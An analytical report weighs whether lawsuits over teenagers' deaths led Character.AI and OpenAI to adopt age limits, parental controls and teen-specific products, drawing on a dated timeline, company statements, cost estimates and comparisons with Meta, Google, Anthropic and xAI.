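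### Recalls and published safety records

Studies of recalls disagree about how one company's failure affects its rivals. Ball, Macher and Stern studied medical device recalls, and an early version of their work, *Failures and Innovation*, used 13 years of company data from the FDA. A later version, *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (2019), found that a recall slowed the company's own development of new products but sped up its rivals'. *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, a later summary from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, reports that a single recall delayed the company's new products by up to 43 days, at a cost of more than $10 million in lost revenue.

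Krieger, Li and Thakor found the opposite for drugs withdrawn from the market, according to Galasso and Luo. The affected companies added research projects, mostly by acquiring them, while their rivals cut back. The two results may be compatible. A device recall can tie up engineers who would otherwise design the next model, and it gives rivals a chance to win customers. A company that loses a drug needs to replace it, and rivals with similar drugs may fear that theirs share the fault. Even so, the disagreement suggests that the direction of any spillover between AI companies will be hard to predict.

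A study of mines comes closer to separating the effect of investor pressure from that of safety regulation. Since 2010, US law has required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with other mines. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines whose owners had to report, and productivity also fell. Both groups were subject to the same safety rules, so stricter rules for all mines would not explain the difference.

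The reporting requirement was itself a regulation, but it did not require owners to make their mines safer. It probably worked by drawing investors' attention to the records. AI companies' filings almost never mention specific incidents, so a similar requirement might have a larger effect on AI companies than it had on mine owners. Researchers could test this by comparing listed and privately held AI companies, but they would need an independent count of the harm caused by both. That would be harder to get than it was for mines, which had inspectors and injury records, because AI incident databases depend heavily on press coverage.

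### What could play the part of patents for AI?

The CT study compares features rather than companies, which is the most useful idea to borrow from it and can work even if a lawsuit affects the whole industry. Researchers could compare safeguards for teenagers with unrelated changes to the same chatbots, as long as the lawsuit mainly affects the safeguards.

Patents are a poor record of such changes. The response to the radiation scare took years to appear in them, and a company can add a crisis alert or an age limit without inventing anything. The table lists some alternatives.

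| Record in the CT study | Possible record for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety patents | Changes to safeguards against one kind of harm, taken from release notes, help pages and archived policies | Companies choose what to publish |
| Other patents on the same devices | Unrelated changes to the same chatbot | The same engineers may work on both |
| FDA notifications | App-store version histories and safety reports on new models | Entries are often vague, and many changes need no new version |
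| Number of scans | Time spent using the chatbot | Companies hold most of the data |
| Scanner upgrades | Share of families that turn on parental controls | Companies hold most of the data |

A company's internal log of changes to its software would be better than any of these public records. It would include the date of each change, even those the company never announced, and might include the request that prompted it. Plaintiffs could obtain such logs in discovery, or a company could share them with researchers voluntarily. Regular testing of the chatbot would reveal some unannounced changes, but not when work on them began.

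Another advantage of patent subclasses over AI records is that the patent office assigns them, so manufacturers can't relabel an invention as a safety measure because of a scandal. Researchers could imitate this by writing definitions in advance and removing dates and company names, so that the people sorting the entries don't know which came after a lawsuit.

Such a study might have enough data even with few companies. Suppose ten companies together record 1,200 product changes a year, and 60 of them (5%, about the share of safety patents in the CT study) address the harm in question. A doubling to 120 after a lawsuit would be very unlikely to happen by chance. A rise to 78, similar to the 30% increase in notifications for radiation devices, could easily be chance. Companies release changes in batches, so the study would need more data than this example suggests.

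The kinds of safety feature that become more common could also help to identify the cause. *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) points out that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and how well they protect a company against lawsuits. A warning that parents ignore but lawyers value would suggest legal pressure, while a control that many parents use would suggest customer demand. The evidence for customer demand would be stronger if teenagers' use of chatbots fell at the same time, as the use of CT scans did.

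Overlapping triggers would be harder to deal with. The radiation scare had a clear starting date, and the comparison covered five years before it and six years after. With chatbots, the parents' suit against OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission's demand for information and the start of California's law on companion chatbots all came within about four months. All three concerned young users' safety, so sorting features by the harm they address would not separate the effects of the three events. A study like Galasso and Luo's could show whether chatbot companies shifted their efforts towards protecting teenagers after August 2025, but not how much the lawsuit contributed.

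## Did lawsuits over teenagers' deaths bring about chatbot age limits and parental controls?

The lawsuits almost certainly affected when OpenAI spoke publicly about protecting teenagers, and they probably affected what OpenAI and Character.AI built. It is less clear whether the companies would have introduced age limits and parental controls without the lawsuits. Two cases matter most. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

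### The order of events

| Date | Deaths, suits and official actions | What companies launched or announced |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | |
| October 22–23, 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI, its founders and Google | Character.AI announces new safeguards |
| December 9–12, 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | |
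| May 21, 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| August 25, 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies about children's safety | |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls "soon" |
| September 2, 2025 | | OpenAI describes the controls; Meta restricts its chatbots' conversations with teenagers |
| September 5, 2025 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI | |
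| September 11, 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information from seven companies | |
| September 16, 2025 | Garcia and Matthew Raine testify to a Senate subcommittee | OpenAI announces age prediction and adds "blackout hours" to the planned controls |
| September 29, 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 13, 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | |
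| October 2025 | | Meta announces parental controls for AI characters |
| October 28, 2025 | Two senators announce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | |
| October 29, 2025 | | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 5, 2025 | New York's law on AI companions takes effect | |
| November 25, 2025 | | Character.AI's ban takes full effect |
| January 1, 2026 | California's law takes effect | |
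| January 7, 2026 | A court filing shows that Garcia has agreed to settle | |
| April 2026 | Seven families sue OpenAI over a school shooting in Canada | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| August 18, 2026 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI on October 14, and Texas sues on October 23 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |

Dates alone can't identify the cause of a launch in the autumn of 2025, because so many lawsuits and official actions occurred then. Between August 25 and October 29, about four days in five fell within two weeks after one of the suits or actions in the table, so a launch on a randomly chosen day would probably have followed one within two weeks.

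Dates can still rule out some explanations. Neither California's law nor New York's was in force when OpenAI launched its controls. The January 2026 settlement can't have required Character.AI to end open-ended chat the previous autumn, although settlement talks may have begun by then.

### What Character.AI said

Character.AI announced new safeguards in October 2024, so close to the filing of Garcia's suit that it must have prepared at least some of them earlier. *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024) reports that the company had invested significantly in trust and safety over the previous six months. That puts the start at about April 2024, two months after Sewell's death and six months before the suit. If the company knew of the death by then, the death could have prompted the investment. But a start date between the death and the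 suit is also the safest one for a defendant to give, so the claim needs support from internal records.

Character.AI's blog post about the safeguards did not mention Sewell, but TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that the company linked to the post from a message of condolence to his family. The company was therefore presenting the safeguards as part of its response to his death, though this does not show why it built them.

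Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers that December and said it had developed the model over the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*. Work therefore began around mid-November, after Garcia sued but before the Texas families did. Garcia's suit could have prompted the project. The Texas suit, filed only three days before the announcement, can't have, though it may have hurried the announcement. The company's statement deserves some trust because it implies, to the company's disadvantage, that it had no separate model for teenagers when Sewell was using the product.

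But Character.AI had already announced some features for minors in October, so the new model may have been part of an existing plan. In both October and December, the company announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline, so a count of announcements would include the same feature twice.

A year later, Character.AI explained its decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s by citing news reports, questions from regulators, and "feedback from regulators, safety experts, and parents", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Futurism noted that the announcement didn't mention the lawsuits. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, declined to discuss them with the *New York Times*. As a defendant, the company had good legal reasons not to credit the lawsuits for the change, so the omission is only weak evidence that they didn't matter.

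Its reference to regulators suggests that the suits also had an indirect role. Several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 suit over Sewell's death, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If those investigations led to some of the regulators' questions, Garcia's suit contributed to the ban through them.

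A move towards video and social media could be another reason Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, but it doesn't explain why adults kept it. The company may have wanted to depend less on chat before it faced any demand to remove teenagers. It launched a video generator, interactive stories and a way to make two characters interact in June 2025, then a social feed in August, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

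### What OpenAI said

OpenAI's statement that it had "planned to share more after our next major update" is good evidence about the timing of its publicity. On September 2, OpenAI added that it was previewing its plans so that people wouldn't have to wait for launches, which suggests it would normally have announced the features later.

Some of the safety work clearly predated the suit. In its post of August 26, OpenAI referred to a post from a few weeks earlier about people in distress. It also described work with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, which almost certainly began before that day. But this work concerned how ChatGPT responds to distress, and it doesn't show that OpenAI had already decided to let parents control a teenager's account.

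OpenAI offered one sentence as evidence that it was working on parental controls before the Raines sued. On September 2, it wrote that "earlier this year" it had begun building "more ways for families to use ChatGPT together" and to decide what worked best at home. This could describe parental controls, or a shared family plan that became parental controls after the lawsuit. "Earlier this year" could mean before or after Adam Raine's death in April. A dated product plan would show what OpenAI was building and when it started.

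Even if OpenAI started work on parental controls in January 2025, lawsuits may have been the reason. By then Garcia and the Texas families had sued Character.AI, which had promised parental controls for the first quarter of 2025, according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*. OpenAI's managers could see that a chatbot company without such controls might be sued next. An early start would rule out the Raine suit as the reason the work began, but not the suits against Character.AI.

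OpenAI's speed is ambiguous evidence of whether the Raines' lawsuit prompted its parental controls. On August 26 the company promised the controls "soon" and said it was considering a way for ChatGPT to alert a contact chosen by the user. The parental controls arrived 34 days later. Six months later, OpenAI still hadn't released the trusted contact feature for adults, which its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said was coming soon. The parental controls may have been much closer to completion when the Raines sued, which would support OpenAI's account. Or the suit may have made features for teenagers more urgent than features for adults. The short gap doesn't prove that OpenAI started work before the suit, because Character.AI developed its teen model, also a substantial safeguard, in about a month.

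The content of the controls changed between the four posts.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI told parents to expect |
|---|---|
| August 26 | Options to "gain more insight into, and shape" how teenagers use ChatGPT |
| September 2 | Linked accounts, rules for how ChatGPT responds, switches for memory and chat history, and alerts about acute distress |
| September 16 | Blackout hours as well, and possible contact with the police if the company can't reach a parent in an emergency |
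| September 29 | A launch with these settings and new switches for voice mode, image generation and the use of chats in training |

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) described blackout hours as a new control and said the company had spent the previous two weeks expanding its conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. More strikingly, OpenAI changed its position on contacting police. On August 26, it had said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Three weeks later, it was prepared to do so for a teenager in a rare emergency, although it was still working out the process at launch.

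The Raines had asked the court to require age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI soon offered versions of the first two. Its September plans did not include the third, even though the Raines alleged that OpenAI already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The overlap is modest evidence that the suit influenced OpenAI, because parental controls and age checks are obvious features for almost any product that teenagers use, and the family and the company could easily have thought of them separately.

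### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026 is harder to attribute to the lawsuits because much of it was not new. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the launch as building on the company's existing parental controls, age prediction and rules for how its models treat minors. The additions included homework reminders, scheduled study hours, warnings before teenagers upload sensitive images, and alerts to parents about eating disorders.

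OpenAI presented ChatGPT for Teens mainly as a way to learn and launched it just before the American school year, a date that ordinary product planning explains well. But ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) places the launch among several legal troubles, including Florida's suit in June. The week before the launch, Massachusetts prosecutors had also charged a 17-year-old with two murders and said the teenager had discussed with ChatGPT fantasies of killing family members. Those charges came too late to have prompted a product of this size.

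Some of the additions don't resemble the plaintiffs' complaints. The homework features address teachers' and parents' worry that chatbots let students avoid thinking, though Florida had also accused ChatGPT of weakening users' critical thinking. The eating-disorder alerts match a gap that Common Sense Media identified in 2025, when it judged the leading chatbots much better at recognising suicidal thoughts than other conditions. A feature released during a wave of lawsuits can therefore reflect criticism from researchers.

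### Laws and officials

No American law required OpenAI to offer parental controls when it made them available to all ChatGPT users on September 29, three months before California's law took effect. The FTC had demanded information on September 11, not new features.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence. When OpenAI launched the parental controls, it wrote that the two had helped to inform its approach. Both were then reviewing the company's plan to change its corporate structure, so OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to satisfy them. They had written to OpenAI on September 5 about its safety practices, citing recent deaths, including that of a young Californian. The Raines had made their son's death public ten days earlier. If their lawsuit drew the officials' attention to his death, the officials' influence on the controls was partly an effect of the suit.

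Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s went further than the laws that might have prompted it. California's governor signed the companion chatbot law 16 days before the company announced the ban, but the law doesn't prohibit minors from chatting. New York's law mainly concerns crisis protocols and telling users that they are talking to a machine. The ban also applied outside the United States, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner confirms that under-18s lost open-ended chat from November 25, 2025.

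The ban looks much more like the Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced on October 28, which would have kept AI companions from minors. Character.AI announced its ban the next day. The company can't have designed an age-checking system overnight, but companies often hear about bills before senators announce them, and giving up teenage users voluntarily might have made a federal law seem less necessary. Garcia had testified at the Senate hearing six weeks earlier, so this explanation also traces the ban partly to her suit.

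### What the features cost

Character.AI's bankruptcy papers make it much less certain that the company would have given up about a tenth of its users only under pressure. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's account of a declaration by the current chief executive, Colin Adams, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025. Its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

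With 20 million users, that is about 50 cents of computing and at most 27 cents of revenue per user per month. If teenagers were average users, the ban cost the company up to $530,000 a month in revenue but saved it $1 million in computing. If only half the computing bill depended on the number of users, the ban would have saved about $500,000 and roughly broken even.

Teenagers may have chatted more than adults and paid less, in which case the saving would be larger. But a company that hopes to raise money or find a buyer doesn't want its audience to shrink. Computing costs fell to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, but Adams credited cheaper chips and a switch to modified open-weight models. So although the ban turned users away, the cost test provides little support for attributing it to outside pressure.

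Parental controls are a small burden on OpenAI. A teenager has to accept a parent's invitation, the settings are optional, and parents may be more willing to allow a chatbot that they can supervise. Age prediction is a bigger burden, because OpenAI said it would treat users as minors when it wasn't sure of their age, so some adults have to prove their age. But the company also said that doing so would "unlock adult capabilities". Age checks therefore had a commercial use, since they could help OpenAI offer adults a less restricted product.

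### What other chatbot companies did

| Company | Legal position by September 2025 | Approach to teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Defendant in suits over its chatbots since October 2024 | Separate model in December 2024; end of open-ended chat in November 2025 |
| OpenAI | Defendant in the Raine suit since August 2025 | Parental controls in September 2025 |
| Google | Co-defendant in Garcia's suit, over Character.AI's chatbot | Began opening its Gemini chatbot to under-13s in 2025, with controls for parents |
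| Meta | Defendant in suits over its social networks | New chatbot restrictions in September 2025; parental controls announced in October |
| Anthropic | No known suit over a teenager's death | Allows only adults to use Claude |
| xAI | No known suit over a teenager's death | Launched flirtatious animated companions in July 2025 |

The difference in timing between Character.AI and OpenAI supports the view that the lawsuits prompted these changes. Within two months after Garcia sued, Character.AI had announced a model for teenagers and promised parental controls. OpenAI, which did not yet face such a suit, went another ten months without launching its own controls, then launched them 34 days after the Raines sued. Better models and general news about AI do not easily explain this difference, because they affected both companies. However, Character.AI sold companionship and role-play to users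 as young as 13, so it had more reason to act first even without a suit.

Meta's behaviour is evidence against the lawsuits having caused these changes. By September 2, Meta was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with teenagers, and from having inappropriate romantic conversations with them, Claims Journal reported. The families suing OpenAI had no claim against Meta. Compared with Meta alone, OpenAI shows almost no extra response to the Raine suit.

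For Meta, public exposure may have led to the changes that lawsuits brought about at the other companies. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Reuters had obtained internal Meta guidelines that summer allowing its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. As the discussion of Meta's internal messages showed, its leaders had reportedly rejected parental controls in early 2024.

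xAI would make a poor substitute. A comparison with it would make the effect of the Raine suit look large, since xAI was adding companions while OpenAI was adding controls. But xAI promotes Grok as less restricted than its competitors, and might have behaved differently whoever was suing whom. Anthropic can't show what an unsued company would do for teenagers, because its rules exclude them. Google was already a defendant, and it based Gemini's controls for children on Family Link, a service that it had offered parents for years.

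### Verdicts

| Effect | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat | OpenAI's parental controls |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Probably depended on the suits, largely through officials | Probably did not depend on the Raine suit |
| Timing | Officials probably mattered more than any one suit | The suit probably brought the launch forward |
| Form | Closer to the Senate bill than to any suit | The suit and officials probably changed some details |
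| Announcement | Little sign that a suit set the date | The suit, or news of the death, almost certainly set the date |

Character.AI probably would not have banned open-ended chat for minors by November 2025 if none of the lawsuits had been filed. It had welcomed teenagers since its launch, and no law required it to stop. The ban came only after a year in which families sued, states investigated and senators heard testimony from the first plaintiff. The best objection is that the company was losing money, had new products to offer and may have been glad to serve fewer people. But if it had only wanted to save on computing, it could have limited free accounts for users of all ages instead of singling out minors, the group at the centre of the suits.

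OpenAI would probably have launched parental controls eventually even if the Raines had never sued. Even without trusting OpenAI's sentence about family features, we can infer this because Google and Meta already offered parents controls on their other products, Character.AI had promised some for its chatbot, and more than half of American teenagers who used AI chatbots were using ChatGPT. But OpenAI had operated ChatGPT for almost three years without parental controls, so "eventually" might have meant many years. For that reason, the earlier suits against Character.AI may deserve more credit than the Raine suit for the existence of the controls.

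The suit more plausibly affected when the controls were released. On September 2, OpenAI created a deadline by telling the public that parents would have them within a month. Missing it would have been embarrassing, especially while Matthew Raine was testifying in the Senate. But OpenAI might already have been planning a September release to coincide with the new school year. No public evidence rules that out, so an estimate that the suit sped up the release by weeks or a few months is only a guess. OpenAI's release schedule from early August 2025 would be far better evidence than either side's statements.

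Character.AI's ban came a year after Garcia sued, which shows that her filing alone was not enough to bring it about. The May 2025 ruling raised the chance of a jury trial, but the ban came five months later. Its timing fits better with the cluster of official actions in September and October. Plaintiffs can answer that pressure from a lawsuit builds slowly as trial approaches, and Garcia also helped bring about some of that official attention.

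OpenAI's new willingness to contact the police about a teenager at risk of self-harm is the change that looks most like a response to outside pressure. In August the company had cited privacy as its reason for not doing so, but within three weeks it put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy. Product teams routinely add settings such as blackout hours when building a feature, but they rarely reverse a stated policy on privacy. However, OpenAI had described its August position as current rather than permanent, and its talks with officials could explain the change equally well as the lawsuit.

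The evidence is strongest for the announcement, because OpenAI said that recent cases had led it to publish sooner than planned, and it published the post on the day of the suit. A company that published such posts once a month would have about a 3% chance of publishing on any particular day by coincidence. But the publicity, rather than the suit itself, may have prompted the post. The public learned of Adam's death through the suit, and a newspaper investigation without a suit might have had the same effect.

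### Do the features work?

A company that acts to relieve pressure may settle for a feature that looks good in an announcement. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, accused OpenAI of this when it announced the parental controls, which he called "vague promises" and an attempt to change the subject. In his view, the suit had produced publicity but had not made users safer. He had a reason to belittle the controls, though, since an effective fix would have made OpenAI look more responsible.

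Early reporting supported a similar complaint about Character.AI. When Futurism tested suicide-themed chatbots on the platform after the October 2024 announcement, the new hotline pop-up rarely appeared, even when testers urgently declared suicidal intent, and little had changed weeks later. The December 2024 teen model had an equally basic weakness, because the company relied on users to report their own age.

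The 2025 ban divided the families' side. Matthew Bergman, one of their lawyers, told Bloomberg that it was the only time in 30 years of litigation that a company had taken "responsibility in this manner". In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Garcia called the age-verification plan meaningless unless the company explained how it would work. Meetali Jain, another of the families' lawyers, called the ban a "good first step" but said it left the chatbots' design unchanged for vulnerable adults. Jain also worried about teenagers suddenly losing a chatbot they had become emotionally dependent on.

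Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, described the ban as part of a tradition of self-regulation, like film ratings. But she also expected other companies to adopt age verification in response to government investigations and the public outcry generated by the lawsuits. If so, self-regulation and the lawsuits are compatible explanations.

OpenAI admits that determined users can get around its safeguards. Teenagers can also unlink their accounts, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent. In September 2025 Ryan McBain, who led a study of how chatbots respond to questions about suicide, described the changes at OpenAI and Meta as encouraging but incremental, and asked for independent safety benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards. Almost a year later, TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reported that availability was still expanding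 and that OpenAI acknowledged its automated systems could make mistakes.

A more recent death shows the limits of controls that parents have to turn on. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His father, Charbel Habib, says the family had never worried about ChatGPT, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Parents who see no danger have little reason to set up controls. The family's allegation that the chatbot romanticised death remains unproven, and one case can't show how often the controls help other families.

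### Where the litigation stands in late 2026

Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement was only "in principle" at first (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The settlement reduced the chance of a trial, which might have revealed why Character.AI had introduced each safeguard.

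Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy on October 12. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. The states responded that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. By late November, 42 attorneys general were also opposing the sale of users' chats, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The company had scheduled an auction for December 1. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026).

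A sale would test how far the ban on teenagers depends on pressure. A new owner that did not face the old lawsuits might let teenagers back in, particularly if it could run the chatbots more cheaply. If it kept the ban without a court order or law requiring it, the ban would look more like a lasting commercial choice, though the new owner might also keep it to avoid being sued as the last owner was.

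The number of cases against OpenAI is still growing. On January 30, 2026, a judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits, including the Raines', according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. Florida's suit and the eight that other states filed on October 14 are proceeding in their own courts, and Texas filed a suit on October 23. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and said in a filing that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

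A central dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Product liability law would apply only to a product. If Judge Schulman treats ChatGPT as a product, the *Ault* rule could let the families present the parental controls to a jury as evidence, and OpenAI might then have to explain under oath when and why it began building them.
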